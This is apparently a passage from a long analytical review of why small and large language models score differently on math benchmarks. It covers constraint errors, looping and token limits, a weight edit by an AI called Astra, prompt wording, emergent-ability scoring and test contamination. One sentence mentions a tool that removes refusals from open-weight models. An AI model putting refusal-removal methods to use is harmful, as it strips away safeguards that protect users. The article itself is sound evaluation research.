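More seriously, Lin and Huang told Gemini in advance which response was correct. Gemini then had to explain why the larger model had succeeded, and could not answer that the reasoning was equally good or that the smaller model had made a careless slip. Almost any correct solution satisfies a problem's constraints better than an incorrect one, so a judge looking for an advantage could easily cite that.

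Comparing correct and incorrect responses from the same model would be a useful control. Qwen3-8B could solve some of the 115 problems in up to four of ten attempts, which would provide suitable pairs. If Gemini also praised the 8B model's correct responses for using constraints, the theme would describe correct solutions in general rather than larger models. Hiding which response was correct would help too, although a capable judge could often work it out.

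Lin and Huang also didn't analyze problems on which the smaller model did much better. Such problems may be rare, but the two models effectively tied on the paper's physics olympiad problems, where GPT-OSS 20B scored 29.6% and the 120B model 29.3%. If the smaller model also seemed to use constraints better on the problems where it did much better, size would not explain the difference.

The results are a plausible description of how successful responses differ from unsuccessful ones on problems that favor the larger model. For Qwen3, they also reflect differences in training.

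Large models also overlook constraints. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, manually classified 583 MATH problems that Llama 3.3 70B got wrong. The most common specific error, with 77 cases, was applying a theorem whose requirements weren't met or mishandling its conclusion. The model ignored a stated condition in 53 cases and miscalculated in 61.

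In one problem, a friend has at least 200 eggs. Packing them in boxes of 12 leaves one egg over, and so does packing them in boxes of 13. The model answered 157, which satisfies both packing conditions but is less than 200. The correct answer is 313.

The researchers then added five reminders to the prompt, such as to check that the solution had used every condition. They tested this on 4,300 problems from the same MATH test set, including many of the 583. The reminders reduced Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers by about 3%, from 1,111 to 1,079, and Qwen3-32B's by 36%, from 692 to 443. The researchers did not trace which kinds of error disappeared. But if a model can solve a problem once it is given a reminder, its earlier failure did not show that it lacked the ability.

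Because the study covers one 70B model's errors, it can't show whether small models ignore conditions more often. Yoshida and colleagues do cite earlier work that found smaller models more prone to calculation errors. To compare them directly, people could classify errors from small and large models without knowing which model wrote each response.

### Settling too early on a wrong answer

Small models may also accept a plausible answer without checking it. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open-weight models, from 270 million to 120 billion parameters, with five prompt styles. The tests included AIME and the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Small models were much less accurate than large ones but did not consistently use more tokens. From this and a few sample responses, the researchers concluded that small models often commit too early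 to a wrong answer.

In the clearest example, someone adds up the page numbers of a book, from 1 to *n*, but counts one page twice and gets 1,986. The problem is to find the repeated page. A 3B Qwen model tried *n* = 60, which gives a sum of 1,830, and answered 156, but a 60-page book has no page 156. The book has 62 pages, which gives a sum of 1,953, so the repeated page is 33. The model's answer fitted the equation, but the model didn't check it against the length of the book.

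The rest of the evidence is weaker. Guo and colleagues limited AIME responses to 2,048 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models use. With that limit, we can't infer much from similar response lengths about which models would stop early if they had room to continue. They also collected only one response per prompt from each model, at temperature 0.

Some of the examples don't fit the explanation. In one, Llama 3 8B had to make 24 from 3, 3, 12 and 12. It divided 12 by 3 to get 4, multiplied by 3 to get 12, and added the other 12. This reasoning is valid, but the model reported its final answer as "12 + 12", which the researchers counted as wrong.

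A mistake in the opposite direction affects the puzzle 2, 2, 7, 10. The 3B Qwen model claimed that the puzzle had no solution with four of the five prompts, and the paper marks all four answers correct. But (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2 equals 24, as a 72B Qwen model found. The paper therefore gives the 3B model a success rate of 80% on a puzzle it never solved. The 3B model's false claims are better evidence that it gave up too early than the similar token counts.

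Larger models made the same kind of error on an AIME problem in the paper. The problem asks how many divisors of *n*² are less than *n* but do not divide *n*, where *n* = 2<sup>31</sup>3<sup>19</sup>. Of the 1,228 divisors of *n*² below *n*, 639 divide *n*, which leaves 589. A 32B Qwen model answered 588 with every prompt, probably because it subtracted all 640 divisors of *n*, including *n* itself, which is not less than *n*. The 3B model got the right answer with one prompt and the 7B model with two. A few cases like these can illustrate an error but can't establish that small models are more prone to it.

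### Problems set in realistic situations

A better test would give models of every size the same problem, with its conditions easier or harder to find. *From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang et al., 2026) does this with a benchmark called ContextMATH, which rewrites problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 as realistic stories with the same underlying mathematics. For the two AIME exams, it also includes a version in which the solver has to work out some of the conditions. For example, a problem might give the number of different pairs that a set of indicator lights can form (300) instead of the number of lights (25).

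OpenAI's o1-mini drafted the new versions, and three experts checked that they were clear and equivalent to the originals. The table shows results for Qwen3, averaged over the two AIME exams and 16 attempts per problem. The last two columns combine the story and hidden-condition versions and come from a separate task, in which the model had to extract the mathematical problem from the story without solving it.

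| Qwen3 model | Original (%) | Story (%) | Hidden conditions (%) | Problem extracted correctly (%) | Solved when extracted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 12 | 6 | 1 | 39 | 4 |
| 1.7B | 40 | 27 | 12 | 57 | 25 |
| 4B | 67 | 46 | 34 | 56 | 56 |
| 8B | 69 | 55 | 39 | 71 | 54 |
| 14B | 76 | 57 | 46 | 69 | 62 |
| 32B | 76 | 61 | 51 | 71 | 60 |

Every model did worse when the conditions were harder to find, and the smaller ones generally lost a greater share of their original score. Hidden conditions cut the 32B model's score by about a third, the 4B model's by half and the 0.6B model's by almost nine-tenths. The gap between the 8B and 32B models grew from 6 points on the original problems to 12 with hidden conditions. That increase is fairly uncertain because there were only 60 problems, but it appeared on both exams.

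The 8B and 32B models extracted the problem correctly equally often, and with hidden conditions the 8B model was slightly ahead, at 67.1% to 64.6%. When they had extracted the problem correctly, the 8B model solved it 48.5% of the time and the 32B model 57.7%. For this pair, which is also one of Lin and Huang's, the larger model's advantage seems to come more from using the conditions than from identifying them.

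In other cases, larger models did extract problems more accurately. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the share of problems extracted correctly across all the tests rose from 57% at 7B to 70% at 32B. Qwen3-0.6B also extracted far fewer problems correctly than the larger Qwen3 models, but it was limited more by its ability to solve them, since it solved only 4% of the AIME problems it had extracted correctly.

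The extraction task is an imperfect guide to what happens when a model solves the story directly. The 32B model made extraction errors on about a fifth of the problems it solved correctly. Another AI model, o1-mini, judged the extractions, and in a check it agreed with human judgments more than 90% of the time.

Cao and colleagues also had one model extract the problem and another solve it. The table shows the average accuracy for each combination of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

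| | Solved by 8B (%) | Solved by 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted by 8B | 48.9 | 51.8 |
| Extracted by 14B | 53.4 | 56.2 |

Using the 14B model to extract the problem raised accuracy by about 4.5 points, whichever model solved it. Using it to solve the problem raised accuracy by about 3 points. The choice of model therefore mattered somewhat more for extraction than for solving here, although the automated judge had rated the two models about equally good at extraction. Each story had only one extracted version, so a few good or bad extractions could have affected the result. Both models scored highest when they solved the story directly, at 53.9% and 57.7%.

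The researchers had GPT-5 classify the errors that three larger models, including Qwen3-32B, made on rewritten versions of problems they had solved in the original form. About 80% of the errors came from setting up the wrong mathematical problem. For example, DeepSeek-R1 did not infer that a gear limited to six rotations per minute must take at least 10 seconds per rotation. The researchers did not repeat this analysis with small models, so the results do not show whether setup errors make up a larger share of small models' errors.

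Training on story problems helped larger models more than smaller ones. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 base models on either 50,000 ordinary math problems or 50,000 story versions. On AIME 2024 with hidden conditions, the models trained on stories outscored those trained on ordinary problems by 3.1 points at 4B, 10.6 at 8B and 13.6 at 14B. The gap between the 4B and 14B models was 11.0 points after training on ordinary problems and 21.5 after training on stories. The training sets also differed in which model had written the solutions, so the stories may not explain the whole improvement.

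## Answers that never arrive: loops, token limits and long-windedness

Researchers can study a model's reasoning errors only in responses that reach an answer. Some responses never reach one, and a marking program scores them zero, just as it does wrong answers. If one size of model finishes less often than another, part of the gap between their scores comes from unfinished responses.

### How a missing answer becomes a wrong mark

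In a loop, a model repeats the same few lines until it reaches the token limit. Its output becomes part of its input, so a passage that has appeared several times is likely to appear again. A low temperature makes the loop harder to escape. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token of the repeated passage has a 99% chance and a single alternative has the other 1%. The model then breaks the pattern about once in 100 tokens. At temperature 0.6, it does so about once in 2,100.

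A response can also make steady progress but exceed the token limit. Or it can finish in a form the marking program can't read, such as a MATH answer outside the required box.

Separating these cases from wrong answers takes little work. Software for running models usually records whether a response ended by itself or reached the token limit, and the marking program can record whether it found an answer. The evaluator can then report the share of responses that were correct, readable but wrong, cut off, or finished without a readable answer. If every response had contained a readable answer, the model's accuracy would have been at least its ordinary score, and at most that score plus the share of responses with no readable answer.

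Dividing the number of correct answers by only the number of readable ones usually overstates the model's accuracy, because easy problems take fewer tokens and so make up a larger share of the finished responses.

Rerunning the cut-off problems with a higher token limit helps show what went wrong. A response that was merely long will finish, while a loop will usually fill the new limit too. A person can look for the answer in the unreadable responses.

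### A small model that rarely finished

Most of the failures of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, were unfinished answers. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics by changing its weights directly, without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. Franzen (2026) lists the results in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, including those on IFEval, a test of instruction-following.

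| Measure | Original (%) | Edited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 score | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K score | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval score | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 responses that reached the limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

Only 7.0% of the original model's MATH-500 responses ended before the 32,768-token limit. Since 7.9% were correct, at least a few must have contained a readable answer and then continued to the limit. At most 7.0% finished with a wrong answer. The original score was therefore compatible with any level of ability from 7.9% to at least 93%.

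The IFEval score tripled even though Astra had worked only with math problems, which suggests that the edit removed a general obstacle. Takehi and colleagues also think the edit let the model finish answers it could already work out, rather than making it better at mathematics.

### How the edit works

Barry (2026) explains the edit in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* As Qwen3.5-0.8B processes a token, it keeps a list of 1,024 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. When the model loops, the numbers shift in a consistent direction.

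To find that direction, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a passage of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. Astra ran all eight texts through the model, recorded the residual stream at one layer, and averaged it separately over the looping and productive texts. The loop direction *u* is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1.

Astra then looked for weights that push the residual stream toward *u*. Part of each layer ends with a matrix of 3,584 columns, and what this part adds to the residual stream is a weighted sum of those columns. If *w* is one column, the amount of *u* in it is *u* · *w*. The edit replaces the column with

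*w* − α(*u* · *w*)*u*,

where α sets the strength. At α = 1, the column no longer contains any of *u*. At α = 6, a column that used to add an amount *a* of the loop direction adds −5*a*, so it now pushes the model away from looping.

Astra tried several versions on practice problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No edit | about 9 |
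| Random direction instead of *u* | 12.5 |
| α = 1 in all columns | 33 |
| α = 2 in all columns | 43 |
| α = 3 in all columns | 48 |
| α = 6 in 64 columns per layer | 55 |

The random direction was a control. It should have helped about as much as *u* did if any disturbance to these layers could stop the loops, but it barely raised accuracy. Each version ran on a fresh batch of problems, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

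The final edit used the 64 columns in each layer that added the most *u* on looping text. Each column has 1,024 weights, for a total of 131,072. Astra took about 15 minutes to find the direction and about eight hours to choose the columns and the strength. According to Franzen, the whole run lasted 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to come back online.

Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra smaller budgets. In the run above, it could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts. With 10 batches, 87.2% of the edited model's MATH-500 responses still reached the token limit, and the score was 12.3%. With 25 batches, the figures were 86.4% and 14.1%. So the score rose sharply only when most of the loops stopped.

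IFEval did not follow the same pattern. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports a score of 49.0% with 10 batches but only 39.9% with 25. Astra had one run at each budget, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### The same low score for a different reason

Gemma 3 270M, a Google model about a third the size of the original Qwen model, scored almost the same on MATH-500, at 6.8%, but only 8.5% of its responses reached the token limit. Astra tried to improve this model too, and the best edit scored 7.7%, a gain that Astra reported as "not established."

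Ending the cut-offs could be expected to bring a gain of only about that size. If Gemma's cut-off responses had been as accurate as its finished ones, its score would have risen by about 0.6 points.

An evaluator who saw only the two scores from before the edits would have judged the models about equally weak at mathematics, but they differed in how many of their responses were cut off. Gemma usually finished its responses and was usually wrong. A finished wrong answer is much better evidence of missing ability than a response that stops mid-loop.

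### Other ways to stop the loops

Barry noticed that Astra had spent most of its time on a problem that standard software can solve. The edit must push the model away from *u* when it is looping and leave it alone otherwise. The size of the push at a given token is *v* · *h*, where *v* lists how much of *u* the edit adds to each column and *h* lists how active each column is. Both requirements are therefore linear inequalities:

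*v* · *h* ≤ −δ for looping tokens,

|*v* · *h*| ≤ ε for productive tokens.

A linear program finds the *v* with the smallest total size, Σ|*v<sub>j</sub>*|, that comes closest to meeting them. Minimizing this sum tends to set most entries to exactly zero, so the solution also determines which columns to change. Barry kept eight columns per layer and solved the problem again, which took about a minute each time.

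He tested two versions on problems he had not used for fitting. One used the loop direction from Astra. For the other, he labeled tokens in the model's own responses with a simple repetition detector and calculated a direction from those labels, without help from any language model.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
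| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
| Linear program, Barry's direction | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

All three edits raise the MATH-500 score to about 50%, so the improvement doesn't depend on the particular weights Astra chose. But both linear programs reused Astra's choice of layers. Barry also reports the same effect from a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the residual stream while a model runs, without changing its weights.

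Several critics questioned how remarkable Astra's work was. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have done what Astra did, and compares it to the method the tool Heretic uses to remove refusals from open-weight models. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the researchers presented the Qwen result alongside experiments in which Astra read the raw weights of tiny networks without tools. When working on Qwen, Astra had Python and could run the model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also thinks the two topics should be discussed separately.

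These objections concern Astra's abilities and don't affect the explanation of Qwen's low score. Goedecke gets one detail of that explanation wrong. He says the model began to loop after 32,000 tokens, but the researchers cut the responses off at roughly that length, so the loops must have begun earlier.

### Was the original score a fair one?

Maier's criticism matters more here. Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with simpler ways of stopping loops, such as different settings. Alibaba ships Qwen3.5-0.8B with its thinking mode off and warns that this size is more prone to loops in that mode than the others in the family.

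Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes two independent checks. In one, Jonathan Coletti ran the original and edited models on MATH-500 in both modes.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Thinking on (%) | Thinking off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4 | 45.8 |
| Edited | 50.2 | 43.6 |

Turning thinking off raised the original model's score by 38 points. With thinking off, the edit lowered the score by 2.2 points (95% interval 0.1 to 4.3). The edited model with thinking on scored 4.4 points higher than the original with thinking off. This may be a benefit of longer reasoning, but the comparison is unclear because about a third of the edited model's thinking responses had reached the token limit in the first experiment.

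The researchers also departed from the developers' advice for thinking mode by using a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0 and a limit of 32,768 tokens instead of the 81,920 advised for competition mathematics. The lower temperature may have made loops more persistent. The lower limit probably mattered less, since a model stuck in a loop can also repeat itself for 81,920 tokens.

Takehi and colleagues reply that they chose a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights." That is a fair defense of an experiment on repairing loops, but 7.9% is still a poor estimate of the model's mathematical ability, because it scores about six times as high in its developers' default mode.

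The failures do affect anyone who runs the model in thinking mode at those settings. The smallest model in the family is the most prone to loops, so a comparison of sizes in that mode would also favor the larger ones. It would mix the difference in how reliably the models finish with any difference in their mathematical ability.

### The errors that remain

In the second check that Novaknown describes, a GitHub user collected 2,000 responses from the original model in each mode. With thinking on, about 1,860 reached the token limit. With thinking off, only six did, and the score was between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how the user counted answers.

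So even in the better mode, about half of the responses ended on their own without a correct answer. Unreadable answers might explain some of them, since changing the counting rule alone moved the score by 7.7 points, nearly as much as the original model's entire score with thinking on. Most of the rest are probably mathematical errors, although only repeated attempts could show whether the model can't solve those problems or solves them inconsistently.

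The results for the edited model are less conclusive. A third of its responses still reached the token limit. At least 18.8% finished without a correct answer, so its score would have been at most 81.2% even if every cut-off response had been correct.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% on MATH-500 for a larger model, the 1.5B one that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The original Qwen model scored 77 points lower and the edited one about 37 points lower, so about half of the apparent gap was due to answers that Qwen never finished. The models also differ in training, so size alone can't be assumed to explain the remaining 37 points.

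With thinking off, a shorter limit also lowers the score. When the GitHub user set the limit to 8,000 tokens, the original model scored 30.0%, at least 14 points lower than with 32,768. Many of its correct answers therefore took more than 8,000 tokens, even though this mode is meant to avoid long reasoning traces.

The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI on a budget, reported in 2025 that the Instruct versions of Qwen3, which have no thinking mode, wrote thousands of tokens of hesitations and partial attempts on AIME-style problems. An evaluator who expects such a model to be brief may set the token limit too low. Giving every model size the same limit is also unfair if one size needs more tokens than another to reach the same answer.

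### When the larger model writes too much

Long answers might also count against large models. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models, from 0.5B to 405B parameters, on 1,485 problems from five tests. Each model gave one answer per problem at temperature 0. Hakim called models of up to 10B "small" and those of at least 70B "large."

The large models' average accuracy was higher by at least about 5 points on 715 of the problems, and the small models' was higher by at least that much on 115. Hakim then retested three small and four large models on those 115. With the ordinary prompt, the small models scored 84.4% and the large ones 40.2%. When the prompt asked for a short answer, the large models rose to 66.5% and the small ones fell to 81.3%, which cut the gap from 44.2 points to 14.8.

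Hakim concludes that large models can solve these problems but "overthink" them, adding errors as they elaborate. The table shows the small models' lead in points on each test. A negative number means the large models led.

| Test | Problems | Ordinary prompt | Short-answer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
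| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |

The wording of the prompts suggests a simpler explanation. CommonsenseQA, ARC-Easy and MMLU-STEM are multiple-choice tests, and the marking program checked for the letter of an option. The ordinary prompt gave the question and the word "Answer," but didn't ask for a letter. The short-answer prompt asked for "just the letter and ONE sentence explanation." A model that named the right option in words could therefore have been marked wrong with the first prompt and right with the second, with no change in its reasoning.

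The results fit this explanation well. Weighted by the number of problems, the three multiple-choice tests account for about 92% of the fall in the gap. On BoolQ, where the ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No," the gap didn't fall at all. Hakim suggests that BoolQ needs more elaboration, but its "short" prompt allowed up to ten words with a reason, which is longer than the ordinary prompt allowed.

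Hakim also read 100 of the large models' failures and attributed many of them to excessive reasoning. The share was highest on BoolQ, at 82%, where asking for brevity didn't help. It was only 43% on ARC-Easy, where the gap fell the most. If overthinking were the main cause, we would expect brevity to help more on BoolQ than on ARC-Easy.

An evaluator could separate the two explanations by asking for a letter at the end without limiting the length, or by asking for a short answer without mentioning letters.

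### How Hakim chose the problems and the models

The 115 problems were also the ones on which the large models had done unusually badly, so regression to the mean would narrow the gap on almost any new prompt. The ordinary-prompt condition doesn't correct for this because, at temperature 0, it largely reproduces the responses Hakim used to select the problems, including the unlucky ones. Rewording the prompt without asking for brevity would have shown how much of the improvement came from simply changing the prompt. The small models' accuracy fell by only 3 points, though, so regression to the mean probably isn't the whole explanation.

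The choice of models also widened the gap. Hakim acknowledges picking large models that were especially prone to the problem, and calls the measured reduction an upper estimate. The average gap on the 115 problems was 28.4 points across all the models in the study, compared with 44.2 in the retest.

Two of the four "large" models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek's 67B model, were below Hakim's own threshold of 70B. The paper's model list includes the DeepSeek model only in its base version, and a base model is especially likely to answer in a form that the marking program can't read. The main text also lists a different Llama 70B model and a different small Qwen model from those in the appendix.

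The original 31 models have a similar problem. Hakim describes 10 of them as small and 11 as large, but the list has 19 models with up to 10B parameters and only four with at least 70B, all from the Llama 3 generation. If those four represent all large models, one model's failure on a problem lowers their average by 25 points.

There is even less evidence about mathematics. Only 13 of the 115 problems came from GSM8K, so each one counts for 7.7 percentage points. The large models' 7.7-point lead with the short-answer prompt is a difference of one problem.

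Cut-off answers may have contributed too. Hakim limited every response to 512 tokens and marked it wrong if the program found no answer. The large models' median response was 197 tokens with the ordinary prompt and 78 with the short-answer prompt, so most responses were well under the limit. But response lengths varied most on GSM8K, where a few cut-off solutions among 13 problems could have produced the whole change.

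Hakim checked the marking program by hand on 200 random responses and found it had read 98.5% of them correctly. That is a good rate for the study as a whole, but a 1.5% error rate would still mean about 690 misread responses among the study's 46,035. These would tend to be more common among the problems Hakim selected because large models seemed to fail them.

The experiment shows that changing the prompt can shrink or reverse a gap between model sizes. It is much weaker evidence that large models reason themselves into wrong answers.

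### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Researchers call it inverse scaling when larger models do worse than smaller ones. Hakim cites the 11 tasks with this pattern found through the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find them, and the 12 found among the 204 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Hakim attributes many of the BIG-Bench cases to quirks of the individual tasks.

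Most of the contest's tasks could mislead a model with memorized text, distracting information or deceptive patterns. These can affect a larger model more because it has learned more from its training data. For example, a prompt might ask a model to finish a famous proverb with an unusual word. A small model that doesn't know the proverb may follow the instruction, while a larger one gives the familiar ending.

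GSM8K's problems weren't written as traps of this kind, so evidence from those tasks doesn't make Hakim's explanation more likely. The failure on the proverb task also differs from a loop or a missing letter. The larger model's answer is complete and readable, and it would still be wrong under a higher token limit or a more tolerant marking program.

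## How the choice of test shapes the gap

Even when every response ends in a readable answer, the gap between two models' scores depends on the problems in the test. Llama 2 13B scored 14.1 points higher than the 7B model on GSM8K but only 1.4 points higher on MATH. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could conclude that the larger model was much better or hardly better, depending on the test.

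### Why long problems can widen a gap

Suppose a small model gets each step of a solution right 90% of the time, a larger model does so 98% of the time, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. A model with per-step accuracy *p* then has a *p<sup>n</sup>* chance of solving a problem with *n* steps.

| Steps | Small model (%) | Large model (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 98 | 8 |
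| 2 | 81 | 96 | 15 |
| 10 | 35 | 82 | 47 |
| 30 | 4 | 55 | 50 |
| 100 | <0.1 | 13 | 13 |

The small model gets nine steps out of ten right, but on 30-step problems it seems to lack an ability that the larger one has. The gap in accuracy between the two models peaks at about 55 points near 19 steps, then shrinks as problems get longer and both models fail most of the time.

The same formula can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. On 30-step problems, improving the accuracy per step from 80% to 90% raises the score by 4 points, while improving it from 90% to 99% raises the score by 70 points. On a chart of scores against model size, the ability would seem to appear at a particular size.

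The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every step is equally likely to go wrong. In practice, some problems are harder than others. If a model gets every step right on half the problems and 80% of steps right on the rest, it still averages 90% per step, but it solves about 50% of 30-step problems instead of 4%. A model that checks its work can also recover from a mistake.

Other effects lower the score. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes long responses in which models contradicted themselves and replaced correct steps with wrong ones. The same step can also be harder in one setting than in another. For *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) took calculations that nine models had got wrong inside word problems and asked for each one on its own. The models did much better,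 but the study retested only the failures, so almost any change of wording would have produced some improvement. Small models' shortfall on the chained problems of Compositional GSM is stronger evidence that accuracy per step can fall when steps depend on each other.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers disagreed about whether some abilities really appear suddenly as models grow. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Test scores for such an ability stay near chance up to a certain model size and are well above chance beyond it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning as an example of an emergent ability.

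Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method could create these jumps. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), they tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic, including two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, because an answer counted only if it was completely right. When they instead measured how many tokens separated each answer from the correct one, performance improved smoothly.

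The calculation for steps also applies to the tokens of an answer. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80% to 95% as models grow. The share of completely correct answers then rises from 6% to 41% to 81%. The average number of wrong tokens falls from 2 to 0.8 to 0.2, in direct proportion to the error rate per token.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether all-or-nothing scoring explained the jumps. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained, so they concluded that the scoring was not a complete explanation.

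Partial credit can also reward answers that are far from correct. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 differs by only one token but is off by 7,000. According to the survey, scores on some tasks, including modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), still jump even when partial credit is given.

A similar objection applies to multiple-choice tests. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticizes the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. Suppose a model ignores the question and always gives the first of four options a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. If the correct option is equally likely to be in any position, the model's average score is 1.02, where lower is better. A model that always gives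 each option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore improve smoothly even if the model learns nothing about the questions.

The best measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Scoring only exact answers suits someone who needs correct sums, and a sharp rise in that score is a real change for them. Partial credit is more useful for judging whether a small model is close to succeeding, if it rewards mathematical progress and not just text that resembles the correct answer.

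### Training the same size many times

Most charts in this dispute showed one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small models from different random seeds. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method had not created them. A model needed a minimum size to learn the task, but that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

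Zhao and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the model further on news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture of data. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the 0.5B models split into a group that scored near 0% and another that scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The 1.5B models all scored around that level or higher. The low-scoring models had failed to learn the answer format, so this gap came largely from output failures. With more than 20% MMLU data, all the 0.5B models also scored around or above chance.

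These results complicate comparisons between released models, because developers usually release one model per size. Suppose half of all training runs at 1B learn a skill and 90% of runs at 7B do. With one model of each size, there is a 45% chance that only the larger one has the skill and a 5% chance that only the smaller one does. In either case the difference between the two models would be real and repeatable, but another 1B model trained on the same data might well give the opposite result.

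*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when a skill appears during training, using Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

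The probability of the correct token rose abruptly when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 attention heads (parts of the model that relate tokens to each other) into a version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that attention was the obstacle. But the models were tiny and each task was a single prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a 7B model fails competition problems for the same reason.

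### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test can hide a difference between two models if both solve nearly all of its problems or almost none. K2-Horizon's models from 3.7B to 375B, for example, all score above 92% on GSM8K. Errors in the answer key can also keep a model that solves every problem from scoring 100%. Near the top of the scale, error rates are more informative than scores, because a rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes.

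Llama 2 7B and 13B both solved so few MATH problems that the gap between them could only be small, although 13B solved twice as many GSM8K problems as 7B.

A harder version of the same problems can reveal a difference between the two models, as ContextMATH did for Qwen3-8B and 32B by hiding conditions in the problems. Evaluators can also report results by difficulty level, because a test with a moderate average score may consist mostly of problems too easy or too hard for both models.

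A math test that separates two model sizes in one generation may be too easy for both in the next. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores attainable with a given amount of pre-training computation. On four of six tests, estimates based on earlier models also fitted later ones well, but in mathematical reasoning the attainable score kept rising.

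### New problems to match old ones

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its test problems may be in a model's training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this contamination with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 newly commissioned problems in the same style.

Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K examples and had to write a new problem with a set number of steps. A second person solved it without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They removed more problems so that the remaining answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

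GSM8K and GSM1k seem well matched. When 19 people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two models that predate GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

Many newer models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size and release, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama did so to a lesser extent. The strongest models of the time barely dropped. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems, so a drop didn't mean that a model could only recite answers.

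To look for memorization, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned it a higher probability, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The abstract calls this figure *r*², but the analysis calls it the correlation itself, in which case it would explain only about 13% of the variation in rank.

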